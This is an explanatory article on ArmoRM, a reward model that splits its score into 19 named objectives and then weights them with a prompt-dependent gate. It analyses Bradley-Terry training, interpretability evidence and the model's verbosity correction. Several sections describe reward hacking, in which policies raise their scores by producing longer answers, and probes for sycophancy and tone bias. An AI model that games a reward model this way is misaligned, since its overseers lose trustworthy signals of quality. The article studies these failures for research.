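# Haoxiang Wang's case for splitting a reward model's score into named objectives

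## What a reward model does, and Wang's objection to a single score

A reward model scores answers to prompts, standing in for human judgement when developers train a language model. Once a language model has learned to predict text, its developers usually train it further to produce more answers that the reward model scores highly. Researchers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and call the language model being trained the policy.

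Most reward models give each answer a single score with no breakdown. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024), Haoxiang Wang, then at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, and four co-authors argued that the score should come from separate ratings of named qualities, or objectives, such as helpfulness, correctness, safety and verbosity. They built a reward model with 19 objectives, the Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model (ArmoRM). Wei Xiong contributed equally with Wang, and the other co-authors were Tengyang Xie, Han Zhao and Tong Zhang. Wang's case for named objectives appears only in joint papers and in ArmoRM's model card, so the arguments belong to the group.

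### From pairs of answers to a trained policy

Developers usually train a reward model on comparisons. A person or another AI model looks at two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers collect thousands of these pairs and adjust the reward model until the chosen answers tend to score higher than the rejected ones.

The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answer A has score a and answer B has score b, the probability that a person prefers A is

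P(A over B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Equal scores give A a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 in A's favour gives about 73%, a gap of 2 about 88%, and a gap of 3 about 95%. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the choice the person made. This loss is 0.31 when the chosen answer is 1 point ahead and 1.31 when it is 1 point behind, and the correction is larger in the second case.

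The probabilities depend only on the gap between two answers' scores, so adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt would not change them. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) state formally in *Reward Bias Substitution* that comparisons determine a reward only up to a shift that can differ from prompt to prompt. A score of 4 is therefore meaningful only relative to the score of another answer to the same prompt.

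With the reward model finished, the developers turn to the policy. They let it answer many prompts, score the answers, and change the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. To stop it drifting into nonsense that happens to score well, they subtract a penalty:

training reward = score − λ × (distance from the starting model)

λ sets how strongly the penalty restrains the policy. Other methods use the scores differently. In rejection sampling, developers draw several answers per prompt and fine-tune the policy on the highest-scoring ones. In iterative direct preference learning, the reward model labels which of the policy's own answers are better, and the policy learns from those labels.

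Small errors in the score can become large ones in the policy. In theory, the best policy under the penalised reward multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(score/λ). If λ is 0.1 and two answers start out equally likely, a score gap of 1 makes the higher-scoring answer about 22,000 times as likely. Real training stops well short of that optimum, but it still favours the higher-scoring answer, even when the gap comes from a scoring mistake.

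### Reward hacking, and the case of long answers

Reward hacking means getting high scores from a reward model without the quality the scores should measure. One sign of it is a training score that keeps rising after performance on other tests has begun to fall. Lambert discusses this as over-optimisation in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

Length is the best-studied example. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained policies on three sets of preferences. WebGPT contains human choices between answers to open-ended questions, Stack uses upvotes on technical questions from StackExchange, and RLCD consists of conversations with automatically generated preferences. The researchers grouped answers from before and after training by length and measured how much the score rose within each group. They then repeated the training with the reward model replaced by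 a simple formula that rewarded answers only for being close to a target length.

| Preference data | Mean answer length before and after training (tokens) | Share of score gain not due to length | Win rate with the learned reward | Win rate with the length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

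Tokens are the word fragments that language models process. The win rates are against the starting model, as judged by language models. On WebGPT, almost all of the rise in score came from longer answers. On all three datasets, a reward with no information about content did about as well as the learned one. Stack looks better partly because its answers were already near the length limit before training.

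These judges may themselves favour long answers, as Singhal and colleagues acknowledge, but that cannot be the whole explanation. When the researchers took the longest of eight answers from the starting model, the win rate on WebGPT was only 48%, although those answers were longer on average than the ones from length-only training. Rewarding length can also be legitimate, since a longer answer may contain more information, but the reward model had learned little else. On WebGPT its scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length, and it agreed with the human choice 61.5% of the time. When the researchers balanced the data so that longer answers no longer won more often, the correlation disappeared and agreement fell to 52.6%, barely above chance.

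Newer reward models are still biased by length, but several of them now favour shorter answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models correct and incorrect answers to school mathematics questions, then padded the correct answers from about 171 words to about 477. The padding should not affect whether a correct answer outscores an incorrect one, but it did in all five models. An older model scored the padded answers higher. Several recent ones, whose developers had curated the training data to counter a preference for length, scored them lower, so a short wrong answer could outscore a long right one.

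*BiasReducer* (2026) distinguishes length bias, a preference for longer or shorter answers regardless of quality, from verbosity bias, a preference for needless detail or repetition. Wang and colleagues use the two terms more or less interchangeably.

### The argument for taking the score apart

Wang and colleagues argue that all the common forms of RLHF rely on the reward model, so its faults pass into the policy. They make two complaints about Bradley-Terry reward models.

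One criticism of Bradley-Terry is that it cannot represent complicated preferences. People sometimes prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and giving each answer a single number cannot reproduce that cycle, because numbers always fall into an order. The criticism is fair, but it also applies to ArmoRM, which combines its ratings into one number per answer.

The complaint that matters more for Wang and colleagues' design is that a single score doesn't show people why an answer scored well. They hold that this leaves the reward model open to reward hacking. The connection is weaker than they suggest, because researchers have found biases without named ratings. Singhal and colleagues found the length bias in ordinary single-score models by comparing scores with lengths, and Fein and colleagues found it by padding answers. But both groups had to suspect length before they could test for it. A breakdown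 of the score could reveal a bias that nobody had thought to look for, if the list of objectives includes it.

Some training datasets begin as ratings and later become pairs. UltraFeedback, for example, has ratings for instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, as well as an overall score. To train a Bradley-Terry model, developers compare two answers' overall scores, or the averages of their other four ratings, and record only which answer scored higher. A pair of answers rated 1 and 5 then gets the same label as a pair rated 2 and 3. The label doesn't record the size of the difference or which quality produced it. Wang and colleagues see no reason to assume that discarding this information helps, and they train on the ratings directly.

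This is a reasonable argument about burden of proof, but it supports less than the full proposal. Pairs can preserve the size of a difference if there are enough of them. If human judges split 60 to 40 on close pairs and 95 to 5 on lopsided ones, Bradley-Terry training will learn a small gap for the first and a large gap for the second. This fails when a fixed rule turns ratings into labels, because a 3 then beats a 2 every time. Comparisons can also record the strength of a preference from the start. Lambert describes early RLHF work in which people marked their preference on an eight-point scale, from much better to much worse, before the developers reduced it to a binary label for training. A developer who wanted only to keep the size of the difference could also train a single-score reward model on the overall ratings. Several outputs are needed to keep the other information lost, which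 is the record of which quality made the difference.

In their main example, Wang and colleagues suppose that 40% of a reward model's high score for an answer is due to helpfulness and 60% to length. Anyone who could see this split would recognise the bias toward length. If the reward model also allowed adjustment, that person could base the score entirely on helpfulness.

The 40/60 split is hypothetical and was not measured in any reward model. Since Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero, the split is easier to interpret as a share of the gap between two answers. If answer A leads answer B by 1 point, with 0.4 from helpfulness and 0.6 from length, the model predicts that people prefer A about 73% of the time. Without the length part, A still wins, but its lead falls to 0.4 and the prediction to about 60%. If A is instead less helpful than B by 0.2 and has the same 0.6 advantage for length,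 it leads by 0.4 with length included and trails by 0.2 without it. Removing the length part then reverses which answer the policy learns to imitate.

The arithmetic works only if the helpfulness rating is not biased towards long answers. If the people or models who supplied the ratings tended to call long answers helpful, a score based only on helpfulness would still favour them. Wang and colleagues knew of this problem, and ArmoRM includes a correction for it.

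### Three claims that need different evidence

The example conflates three claims. One is that the score is inspectable, meaning that a person can see which named qualities produced it and by how much. This requires that the rating labelled "helpfulness" track helpfulness and that the weights be intelligible.

Steerability is the claim that changing the weights changes what the reward model favours in the intended way. Inspectability does not guarantee it, since two ratings that rise and fall together are hard to adjust separately, however clearly they are labelled. Steering does not strictly require named objectives either, although it was crude and unreliable when Singhal and colleagues tried it by subtracting a length penalty from an ordinary single score. On RLCD, the penalty cut the average answer from 94 tokens to 72 but also lowered the win rate somewhat. On the other two datasets,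 training failed to raise the reward at all.

The claim that a reward model resists reward hacking is about how the policy behaves after training. Even a perfectly legible reward model could have weaknesses that the policy learns to exploit, because the policy will produce answers unlike those that anybody inspected. Wang and colleagues also warn in their limitations section that malicious actors could use legibility to identify and manipulate the model's weak points.

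Researchers were already rating answers on several qualities before 2024. Wang and colleagues cite HelpSteer, an NVIDIA dataset with human ratings on five qualities, and Llama 2, for which Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. They object that earlier work of this kind mostly combined the ratings by simple means such as a fixed weighted sum, whereas ArmoRM sets the weights according to the prompt. In their previous project, Directional Preference Alignment, they gave another reason for dropping the single score, which is that users differ in the trade-offs they want.

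### What speaks for a single score

A single score is practical partly because its training data is easier to collect. Picking the better of two answers takes one judgement, while rating both on five qualities takes ten, and raters have to learn a definition of each quality and apply it consistently. Ordinary users will pick the better answer without any training. Lambert notes that chat applications now collect such choices in everyday use, and that image generators such as Midjourney offer several pictures and record which one the user selects. Developers commonly train on rankings and mostly keep ratings as additional information. Richer kinds of feedback make collection more complicated. Even a small contract for professional comparisons can cost around half a million dollars, which is a reason to hesitate before asking the same people for several times as many judgements.

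A deeper objection is that a list of qualities may leave out what people care about. Lambert traces RLHF to problems that are hard to specify, and to the "often inexpressible nature of an individual's preferences". Someone may prefer an answer for its tact, or because it dealt with the worry behind the question, and be unable to say so. A comparison still captures that preference, while separate ratings for correctness, coherence and complexity capture it only if it happens to affect one of them. But because a comparison asks for an overall verdict, it also captures the influence of length, flattery and whatever else sways a hurried judge.

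ArmoRM uses both kinds of data. Wang and colleagues started with the internal parameters of an existing Bradley-Terry reward model, added the named ratings, and then used pairs again to learn how much each rating should count. More recently, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) also combined the two approaches in *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*.

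## Nineteen named ratings and what the names mean

ArmoRM first predicts 19 named ratings for an answer and then combines them into one score. All the names come from the first stage, so the claim that people can inspect the score has to be tested there.

### From an answer to nineteen numbers

The prompt and answer go together into the backbone, a large language model with the architecture of Meta's Llama-3 8B. Its internal features at each token depend on all the text before it, so the 4,096 features at the last token can serve as a summary of the whole exchange. To get the rating for each objective, ArmoRM multiplies every feature by a weight specific to that objective and adds up the results. The 19 objectives use about 78,000 weights in total, compared with some 8 billion parameters in the backbone.

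Wang and colleagues fitted the weights to ratings that people or AI judges had already given. The loss for one training answer is

loss = sum over the rated objectives of (predicted rating − given rating)²

A prediction of 0.5 where the rater gave 0.7 adds a squared error of 0.04 to the loss. Minimizing squared error pulls each prediction towards the average rating for answers with similar features, so when raters disagree, the prediction falls between their ratings.

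The training data came from eight datasets with different scales. HelpSteer runs from 0 to 4 and UltraFeedback from 1 to 10, while the safety dataset BeaverTails has only true or false. Wang and colleagues rescaled all the ratings linearly to between 0 and 1, with "safe" as 1 and "unsafe" as 0. In their conversion on ArmoRM's model card, a HelpSteer rating of 3 corresponds to 0.7, so the number has a fixed meaning, unlike a Bradley-Terry score.

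No answer has all 19 ratings. A HelpSteer answer has five, and the loss skips the other 14. Because the backbone stays fixed and no two objectives share a weight, training splits into 19 separate regressions. The weights for code readability come entirely from rated programming answers, and those for safety from about 30,000 BeaverTails examples. ArmoRM still outputs all 19 numbers for every answer, so it rates code readability even when an answer contains no code. Such a rating is an extrapolation, and it is harmless only if the gate, which determines how much each rating counts in the second stage, gives it little influence.

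### Readings from a single-score model

The backbone was already a reward model, which Wang, Xiong and colleagues identify on the model card as FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1. Hanze Dong and colleagues had trained it as a Bradley-Terry model on pairs of responses. The general formula in Wang's paper allows training the backbone and the new weights together, but for ArmoRM the group froze the backbone, saved its features once, and ran an ordinary linear regression on a CPU. This takes little computation, and anyone with a new set of ratings could add a twentieth objective the same way.

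The named ratings are therefore computed from the features of a single-score model. A linear regression can recover a quality only if the features already encode it in a way that a weighted sum can extract. If FsfairX had lost a distinction because it seldom affected which answer people chose, no choice of weights would recover it.

For any one prompt, the gate's weights are fixed, so ArmoRM's final score is a single weighted sum of the 4,096 features, just as FsfairX's score is. But ArmoRM's sum is divided into 19 labelled parts that add up exactly to the score. This is better than guessing afterwards what influenced a single score, though it doesn't guarantee that the labels are right.

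### Who stands behind each name

| Dataset | Rated examples | Objectives |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 35,000 | helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity |
| UltraFeedback | 240,000 | overall score, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness |
| BeaverTails-30k | 30,000 | is-safe |
| CodeUltraFeedback | 50,000 | complexity, style, explanation, instruction following, readability |
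| Prometheus | 200,000 | prometheus-score |
| Argilla-Capybara | 15,000 | overall quality |
| Argilla-OpenOrca | 13,000 | judge-lm |
| Argilla-Math-Preference | 2,400 | none of its own; adds to UltraFeedback's instruction following |

Some of these names refer to specific qualities, such as safety or code readability, so a person who sees that an answer lost points on one of them learns something about the answer. Four of the 19 objectives are overall grades: UltraFeedback's overall score, prometheus-score, Argilla's overall quality and judge-lm, whose name refers to a judge rather than a quality. If an answer's high score comes mainly from prometheus-score, the breakdown doesn't explain what was good about the answer.

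Two of the nineteen ratings are for helpfulness. In HelpSteer, 200 annotators in the United States rated it under guidelines written for that dataset, while in UltraFeedback, GPT-4 rated it under different guidelines. HelpSteer's correctness rating is also close to UltraFeedback's truthfulness rating. Wang and colleagues noticed these overlaps but kept the objectives separate because the judges and guidelines differed.

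Keeping the two separate is sensible, because merging them would have trained one set of weights on two standards and averaged away disagreements between human raters and GPT-4. But it also narrows what the names can mean. "Ultrafeedback-honesty" predicts the honesty rating GPT-4 would give under UltraFeedback's rubric, including whatever GPT-4 tends to mistake for honesty. CodeUltraFeedback's labels also come from an AI judge, so at least ten of the 19 objectives predict a language model's ratings.

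### Whether the ratings follow their labels

Wang and colleagues tested the final score but published no accuracy figures for the separate ratings. Their only comparison is for one answer on the model card, where the five HelpSteer predictions came within about 0.7 points of the human ratings.

Other researchers already rely on the names. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) trained a small Llama model on preferences mixed from pairs of ArmoRM ratings, such as honesty, verbosity and safety, and evaluated it on five individual ArmoRM ratings over 128 prompts. If the honesty rating tracks something other than honesty, a higher score on it doesn't show that the model became more honest.

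The closest to a direct test is *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which froze existing reward models and trained a linear classifier on the last token's features to predict labels for six qualities. One of the models was FsfairX, which is ArmoRM's backbone, and five of the six sets of labels came from HelpSteer, which also supplied some of ArmoRM's training labels. However, the test used classifiers instead of ArmoRM's regression weights. The easier version has two classes for each quality, such as helpful and unhelpful, and the harder version has three.

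| Quality | FsfairX, two classes | FsfairX, three classes | Llama-3 8B Instruct baseline, two classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 83.2% | 81.4% | 77.1% |
| Helpfulness | 66.0% | 67.7% | 63.2% |
| Correctness | 69.8% | 44.9% | 61.8% |
| Coherence | 68.8% | 69.0% | 62.8% |
| Complexity | 90.8% | 58.4% | 87.6% |
| Verbosity | 79.5% | 62.9% | 78.3% |

The helpfulness result is weak. The two classes split about 42 to 58, so always choosing the larger class would be right about 58% of the time, and the features add only 8 points to that. The 90.8% for complexity is much higher but may be less informative. Five other reward models in the test scored exactly 90.9%, as one would expect if about 91% of the answers belong to one class and the classifiers simply learned to choose it. For correctness, the classifier chose the right label among incorrect, partly correct and correct less than half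 the time.

Some of this error must come from the labels, because human raters disagree about helpfulness and no model can predict a rating better than the raters' consistency allows. Huo and colleagues trained ten reward models on different amounts of data and used each to train a policy. For every quality, the classifier's accuracy correlated above 0.8 with the policy's win rate on that quality. This suggests that the readings are not noise, but it doesn't show that a better reading of helpfulness makes a policy more helpful, since more training data may have improved both.

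A name can also be accurate but too broad. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) tested reward models on 1,183 pairs of one safe and one unsafe answer. ArmoRM's final score favoured the safe answer in 84.8% of pairs overall, 90.5% in its best category and 76.4% in discrimination. These figures measure the final score, not the safety rating alone. But the safety rating comes from a true-or-false label, so a reader can't tell from it whether ArmoRM judged an answer for discrimination, dangerous information or something else. This matters somewhat in practice because ArmoRM was one of the two most-downloaded dedicated reward models in the paper's pool in July 2026.

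### Looking inside the backbone

The names describe the last step of a long computation. Nadaf (2026) tried to trace the earlier steps with *reward-lens*, a software library for studying the insides of reward models. Nadaf compared ArmoRM with Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, a single-score model of similar size, on about 695 pairs of answers grouped into four dimensions: helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity.

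For most of these analyses, the library needs one fixed direction in feature space along which the score rises. ArmoRM has no such direction because the gate weights the objectives differently for each prompt. Nadaf instead used the plain average of the 19 objectives' weights. This average counts verbosity as a merit equal to safety and leaves out both the gate and the later correction for verbosity. The results therefore describe a simplified version of ArmoRM's score.

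Each of the 32 layers has an attention part and a feed-forward part, making 64 components in all. Attribution measures how much each component's output adds to the score. In both models, the last feed-forward part ranked among the ten largest contributors for at least 192 of 200 pairs in each of the three larger groups. Patching tests how much the score depends on each component. The researcher runs the model on the better answer, swaps in one component's output from the worse answer, and records how much the score changes.

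The two methods ranked the 64 components differently. Identical rankings would have a correlation of 1, but in ArmoRM the rank correlation was −0.282 for helpfulness, +0.125 for correctness and +0.075 for safety, with a mean of −0.027. In Skywork the mean was −0.256. On Skywork's helpfulness pair, the late layers contributed most, but swapping the early ones changed the score most. Nadaf's explanation is that other paths can make up for a missing late component, but nothing downstream can replace what an early one supplies.

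Nadaf used one pair per dimension for this comparison, so the ArmoRM figure rests on three pairs. Adding up contributions inside the backbone does not reliably explain why the honesty rating was high, but this finding does not affect the arithmetic that turns ratings into a score.

Another of Nadaf's results is more favourable to Wang. For each dimension, Nadaf listed the ten components that contributed most, then measured the overlap between lists by dividing the number of components two lists shared by the number of distinct components across both. Skywork's overlaps ran from 0.82 to 1.00, so any two lists shared nine or ten components. ArmoRM's ran from 0.43 to 0.67, or six to eight shared components. ArmoRM also reached half of its final preference earlier, 64% to 78% of the way through the layers compared with 90% to 93% for Skywork, and varied more from pair to pair.

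Nadaf attributes these differences to ArmoRM's multi-objective design. This fits Wang's idea that separate objectives keep separate qualities apart, but the experiment's design makes it hard to be sure. The gate cannot be the cause, since the analysis left it out. The 19 objectives did not shape the components either, because Wang and colleagues froze the backbone before adding them. The differences must come from the averaged direction or from FsfairX and Skywork being different models. Running the same analysis on FsfairX with its original single score would separate the two explanations. The overlap also relies on attribution, which had just failed to predict what the score depends on.

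The directions for the four qualities are also mixed evidence. Nadaf compared them by cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The values ran from 0.341 to 0.954 in ArmoRM and from 0.534 to 0.917 in Skywork. Some of ArmoRM's qualities are further apart than any of Skywork's, but at least two have almost the same direction despite their different names.

Nadaf also extracted directions for six concepts, including agreement, hedging and confidence, and compared them with the direction of the score. The highest similarity in ArmoRM was 0.080, for both helpfulness and hedging, whereas Skywork's similarities ranged from 0.245 to 0.340. Pushing the features along these directions changed ArmoRM's score about a hundredth as much as Skywork's, but ArmoRM's scores lie on a scale roughly a hundred times smaller, so we can conclude little from that difference.

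The bias probes used ArmoRM's real score. Each probe compares two versions of an answer that differ in one respect, such as a hedged and a confident version with the same content. A positive effect means the model scores the biased version higher.

| Bias | Pairs | ArmoRM | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 3 | −0.02 | −1.13 |
| Confident tone | 2 | +2.40 | −2.08 |
| Formatting | 2 | +0.91 | −0.95 |
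| Sycophancy | 2 | −11.92 | −5.82 |

The effect is the average change in score divided by the spread of the changes. Gains of 0.01 and 0.02 therefore give the same effect as gains of 1 and 2, so a large effect may simply mean that two small gains were similar. A fifth probe, for repetition, had only one pair, so there was no spread and the effect was infinite. Nadaf recommends at least 30 pairs per bias and gives little weight to a further "cascade" score for linked kinds of misbehaviour (0.60 for ArmoRM, 1.00 for Skywork), which also rests on too little data.

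Each probe has only two or three pairs, so the results are leads to follow up. The near-zero figure for length is what Wang's correction for verbosity should produce. The result for confident tone would be more interesting if it held up, because none of the 19 objectives is called confidence. A preference for confident tone would have to affect the score through other ratings, perhaps correctness or helpfulness, and the breakdown would make it look like merit.

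### Finding qualities instead of naming them

In *Sailing by the Stars*, a survey of reward models, Wu (2025) calls ArmoRM's approach effective but says its interpretability "is limited to these predefined objectives". Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) also object, in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, that nobody can see which features of an answer produced each rating. They add that asking for ratings on many qualities is costly and brings in more of the raters' subjectivity.

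Their alternative, SARM, starts from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a model's internal features as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero for any given text. The hope is that each number will stand for one recognisable thing. For the 8B version of Llama-3, the list has 65,536 entries, with at most 192 active at once. The researchers trained the autoencoder on about a billion tokens of web text, then learned one weight per entry from ordinary preference pairs, so no one has to rate honesty or style. The score is the weighted sum of the active entries. Afterwards, GPT-4o writes a description of an entry based on the passages that activate it.

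SARM can in principle reveal a quality that nobody thought to list, such as a preference for a confident tone. SARM's largest version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a newer test of how well reward models recognise the better answer, while ArmoRM scored 66.5. Most of that lead probably comes from newer training pairs, since the single-score Skywork model reached 71.8.

But these entries also have to be named, and the names may not fit. GPT-4o described one entry with a positive weight as "ethical considerations", yet one of the three passages printed in support is a stock closing line that invites further questions. An entry for derogatory and offensive content responds to a mild joke about three men in a bar. Descriptions like these need checking as much as ArmoRM's labels do. *SparseRM* (2025) applied a related method to questions that test truthfulness, and only four of the ten most prominent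 entries related directly to judging whether a statement is correct. *SAFER* (2025) searches an existing reward model only for entries related to safety and keeps only those with the highest relevance rating.

In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) subtracted the rejected answer's features from the chosen answer's for each of 550,000 preference pairs. They then used principal component analysis, rather than ratings or an autoencoder, to find the directions in which these differences vary most, each at right angles to the others. Each direction can serve as a small reward model.

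Using features from a Llama-3 8B reward model, one direction agreed with 89.9% of preferences about user-friendliness, compared with 71.9% for an ordinary single score. Another agreed with 98.1% of preferences about linguistic creativity, compared with 87.5% for the single score. Luo and colleagues picked the best of 100 directions for each quality on test sets as small as about 80 examples, so these figures overstate how well the method works. Luck alone would still fall well short of them, since the best of 100 coin-flippers on 80 examples would be right about 64% of the time.

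The directions don't match human names neatly either. The first and largest was the best of the hundred at general chat, safety, reasoning and scientific rigour, and a single direction was best at linguistic creativity and tied for best at humour. Keeping directions at right angles evidently does not make each one stand for a single quality. Wang's approach has an advantage here, because an objective named in advance comes with raters, a rubric and labels, and anyone who doubts the name can check the predictions against them.

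## How the ratings are weighted into one score

ArmoRM combines its 19 ratings in two steps. First, it subtracts part of the verbosity rating from the others. Then the gate sets the weight of each corrected rating based on the prompt. Anyone can check the weighted sum by hand, but explaining why the weights have those values is much harder.

### A gate that sees only the prompt

Wang and colleagues want the weight given to each rating to depend on the prompt. They reject the simplest method, a weighted sum with the same weights for every prompt, as too rigid. When a prompt is likely to draw out unsafe answers, they want the safety rating to count heavily, so that unsafe answers rank below safe ones. For a mathematics problem, safety hardly matters and the ratings related to helpfulness should dominate.

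The gate takes as input the backbone's 4,096 features at the last token of the prompt. The backbone already computes these features when it processes the whole exchange, so the gate adds almost no computation. The features pass through three hidden layers of 1,024 units each, and a softmax then turns the output into 19 nonnegative weights that sum to 1. The gate has about 6.3 million adjustable parameters, roughly 80 times as many as the layer that computes the ratings.

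The weights depend only on the prompt, so two answers to the same prompt always get the same weights. Any difference between their scores must come from their ratings, which makes comparisons easy to explain. But the weights cannot adjust to what an answer contains. If a harmless-looking question gets a dangerous reply, the safety rating may drop sharply and still have little effect on the score, because the prompt didn't produce a high safety weight.

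Wang and colleagues trained the gate on ten preference datasets totaling about a million pairs, covering general chat, safety, code and mathematics. They kept the backbone and the rating layer fixed and adjusted only the gate and a scaling factor, β. They used the usual Bradley-Terry loss, with both answers' scores multiplied by β.

The scaling factor β is necessary because the ratings lie roughly between 0 and 1 and the weights sum to 1, so the gaps between scores are tiny. Without scaling, a gap of 0.02 would mean a 50.5% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring answer. With β at its starting value of 100, the same gap becomes 2 and the chance rises to about 88%. The training took less than ten minutes on one graphics card.

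This loss measures only how well the final score predicts the chosen answer, not whether a person would find the weights sensible. Many of the ratings rise and fall together, so quite different weights can produce nearly the same scores. If two ratings were always equal, the gate could split a weight of 0.5 between them in any proportion without changing any score, and training would not favour the split a person would choose.

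### Taking verbosity out of the other ratings

Wang and colleagues found that most of the ratings were highly correlated with verbosity. The gate cannot cancel this by counting verbosity against an answer, because its weights are never negative. They therefore correct each rating before the gate's weights apply:

r′ = r − λv

Here r is the original rating, v is the HelpSteer verbosity rating and λ is a constant that differs for each objective. Wang and colleagues chose each λ so that the adjusted rating r′ has zero rank correlation with v on UltraFeedback, meaning that responses ranked higher on one don't generally rank higher or lower on the other. A rating that rises steeply with verbosity needs a large λ.

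Suppose a reward model has two objectives, helpfulness and correctness. The gate gives helpfulness a weight of 0.6 and correctness a weight of 0.4, and λ is 0.5 for helpfulness and 0.4 for correctness.

| | Helpfulness | Correctness | Verbosity | Score without correction | Score with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.740 | 0.464 |
| Answer B | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.788 | 0.374 |

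Without the correction, B scores higher because it is rated slightly more helpful. The correction lowers A's helpfulness to 0.70 − 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.40 and its correctness to 0.80 − 0.4 × 0.60 = 0.56, so A's score is 0.6 × 0.40 + 0.4 × 0.56 = 0.464. B's corrected ratings are 0.33 and 0.44, and its score falls to 0.374.

Leaving the ratings alone and giving verbosity a coefficient of −(0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.4) = −0.46 produces the same result. B's verbosity lead of 0.30 then subtracts 0.138 from its score, while its helpfulness lead of 0.08 adds only 0.048. To win, B would have needed to lead on helpfulness by more than 0.23. That is harsh if B was longer because it contained something useful, since the correction removes the whole correlation between a rating and verbosity, including any part that exists because fuller answers are better.

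The correction also depends on how accurate v is. Because v is a predicted verbosity rating rather than a word count, the correction does not penalize a long answer that the model does not rate as verbose. Each λ is also the same for all prompts. If helpfulness ratings rise steeply with verbosity on essay questions but hardly at all on factual ones, a λ that gives zero correlation over the mixture will be too small for the essay questions and too large for the factual ones.

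Even if each rating has zero correlation with verbosity, the final score may still correlate with it. If Wang and colleagues had used linear correlation and fixed weights, zero correlation for every rating would guarantee zero for their weighted sum. But they used rank correlation, which doesn't have this property, and the gate changes the weights from prompt to prompt. UltraFeedback also supplied training data for both the ratings and the gate, so zero correlation on that dataset is weak evidence about unfamiliar prompts.

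RM-Bench gives some outside evidence. It tests whether a reward model prefers a correct answer to an incorrect one when the two differ in style and length. In its easy pairs, the correct answer has the more elaborate style, and in its hard pairs the incorrect one does. A model indifferent to style would do equally well on both. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, report these accuracies:

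| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 80.4% | 71.5% | 55.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 70.5% | 74.2% | 49.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 88.9% | 71.9% | 42.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |

ArmoRM's accuracy falls by about 25 points from easy to hard pairs, to not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The drop is 47 points for the older Gemma-based model but only about 10 for the newest model in the table, which has a single score and no verbosity correction. RM-Bench varies formatting as well as length, and Wang and colleagues did not publish results for ArmoRM without its verbosity correction, so it is unclear how much the correction helped.

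### Reading the weights for one prompt

ArmoRM's model card shows the whole calculation for one HelpSteer validation prompt, which asks for synonyms of "beautiful". The answer is a list of nine words, including "stunning" twice. Wang and colleagues convert the predicted ratings back to HelpSteer's scale of 0 to 4 and compare them with the human ratings.

| | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
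|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rating | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| ArmoRM's prediction | 2.78 | 2.86 | 3.48 | 1.38 | 1.30 |

All five predictions are somewhat low, but they are close enough to be informative. The card then lists the three largest coefficients, meaning the final multipliers of the ratings after the gate and the verbosity correction:

- code complexity: 0.199
- HelpSteer verbosity: −0.109
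- UltraFeedback instruction following: 0.079

The positive coefficient for instruction following is easy to understand, as is the negative one for verbosity, which comes from the correction. But the largest coefficient is for code complexity, which ArmoRM learned to rate entirely from programming answers, even though neither the prompt nor the answer here contains any code.

Wang and colleagues report these numbers without comment. The code-complexity rating may track some useful quality in ordinary text, such as the amount of detail, so that the gate uses it for something its name doesn't describe. It may also be a proxy for other ratings that correlate with it. We can't tell from the coefficient alone whether either explanation is right, or from one prompt how common such cases are.

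A list of the top three coefficients also leaves out most of the score. The gate's weights sum to 1, and the correction changes only the verbosity coefficient, so code complexity and instruction following together have about 28% of the weight, and the remaining 17 objectives share the other 72%. None of the 16 unlisted coefficients is larger than 0.079, but together they could easily outweigh the three listed.

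Each objective affects the gap between two answers' scores by its coefficient multiplied by the difference in their ratings, so a rating with a large coefficient did not necessarily decide the outcome. If the code-complexity ratings of two answers differed by 0.01, that objective would change the gap by only 0.002. A difference of 0.2 in instruction following would change it by 0.016, eight times as much. To find out why one answer beat another, a person would have to calculate all 19 products.

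The code on the model card confirms that the 19 ratings, each multiplied by its coefficient, add up to the score to within 0.001. For this answer, verbosity lowered the score by about 0.039. ArmoRM doesn't show where the coefficients came from, because the gate computes them internally with its 6.3 million parameters.

### How much the gate adds on RewardBench

Wang and colleagues' main evidence for the gate is its accuracy on RewardBench. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) contains pairs of answers in which one is better for a reason people can verify, such as a bug in the other's code. A reward model is right when it scores the better answer higher, so guessing gets 50%. The overall score averages five categories, giving half weight to the one made up of older preference test sets. Another category, Chat Hard, contains trick questions and pairs in which the worse answer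 is well written but responds to a slightly different request.

To isolate the gate's effect, Wang and colleagues also trained a version of ArmoRM with one fixed list of 19 weights. It used the same ratings and verbosity correction.

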